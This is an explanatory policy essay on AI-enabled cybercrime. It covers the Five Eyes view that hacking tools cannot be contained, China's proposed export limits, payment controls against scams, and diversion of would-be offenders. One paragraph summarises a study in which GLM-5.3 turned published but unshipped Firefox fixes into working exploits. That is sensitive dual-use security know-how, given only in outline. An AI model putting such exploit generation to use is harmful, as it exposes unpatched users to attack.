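The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, seem to have concluded that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their June 2026 warning this way and agrees with that conclusion. China is still trying to restrict such tools. AsiaOne reports that it has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. But export rules would do little about models that are already on thousands of computers.

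The value of the head start depends on patching. A discovered vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed how AI makes this delay more dangerous. Using fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Once users install a fix, it protects them whichever model an attacker uses, but patching can't protect a victim whom a scammer persuades to hand over money.

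Payment controls are the best defence against that kind of fraud, because they cut off access to bank accounts, which AI can't supply. Britain's nearly flat bank losses and the independent review of its policies on payment scams suggest that such controls work, though cryptocurrency remains the main gap. The controls would hinder both newcomers and established gangs, but gangs with their own launderers would adapt more easily.

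Diversion means steering someone away from crime with a warning, a course or supervised work, usually before a prosecution. The best evidence for it still comes from the National Crime Agency's booter adverts, which had only a temporary effect. The police do very little diversion. According to the Home Office, they closed only 29 computer misuse offences by offenders of all ages through education or a similar intervention in England and Wales in the year to March 2025.

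AI companies could try something similar. A chatbot that refuses to help with an attack could also tell the user that the attack is a crime and where to learn security work legally. The adverts reached people as they searched for a booter, and a chatbot's warning would reach them at about the same moment, without anyone having to keep paying Google. It would not reach a teenager who had already downloaded an open-weight model, but few beginners are likely to start with one.
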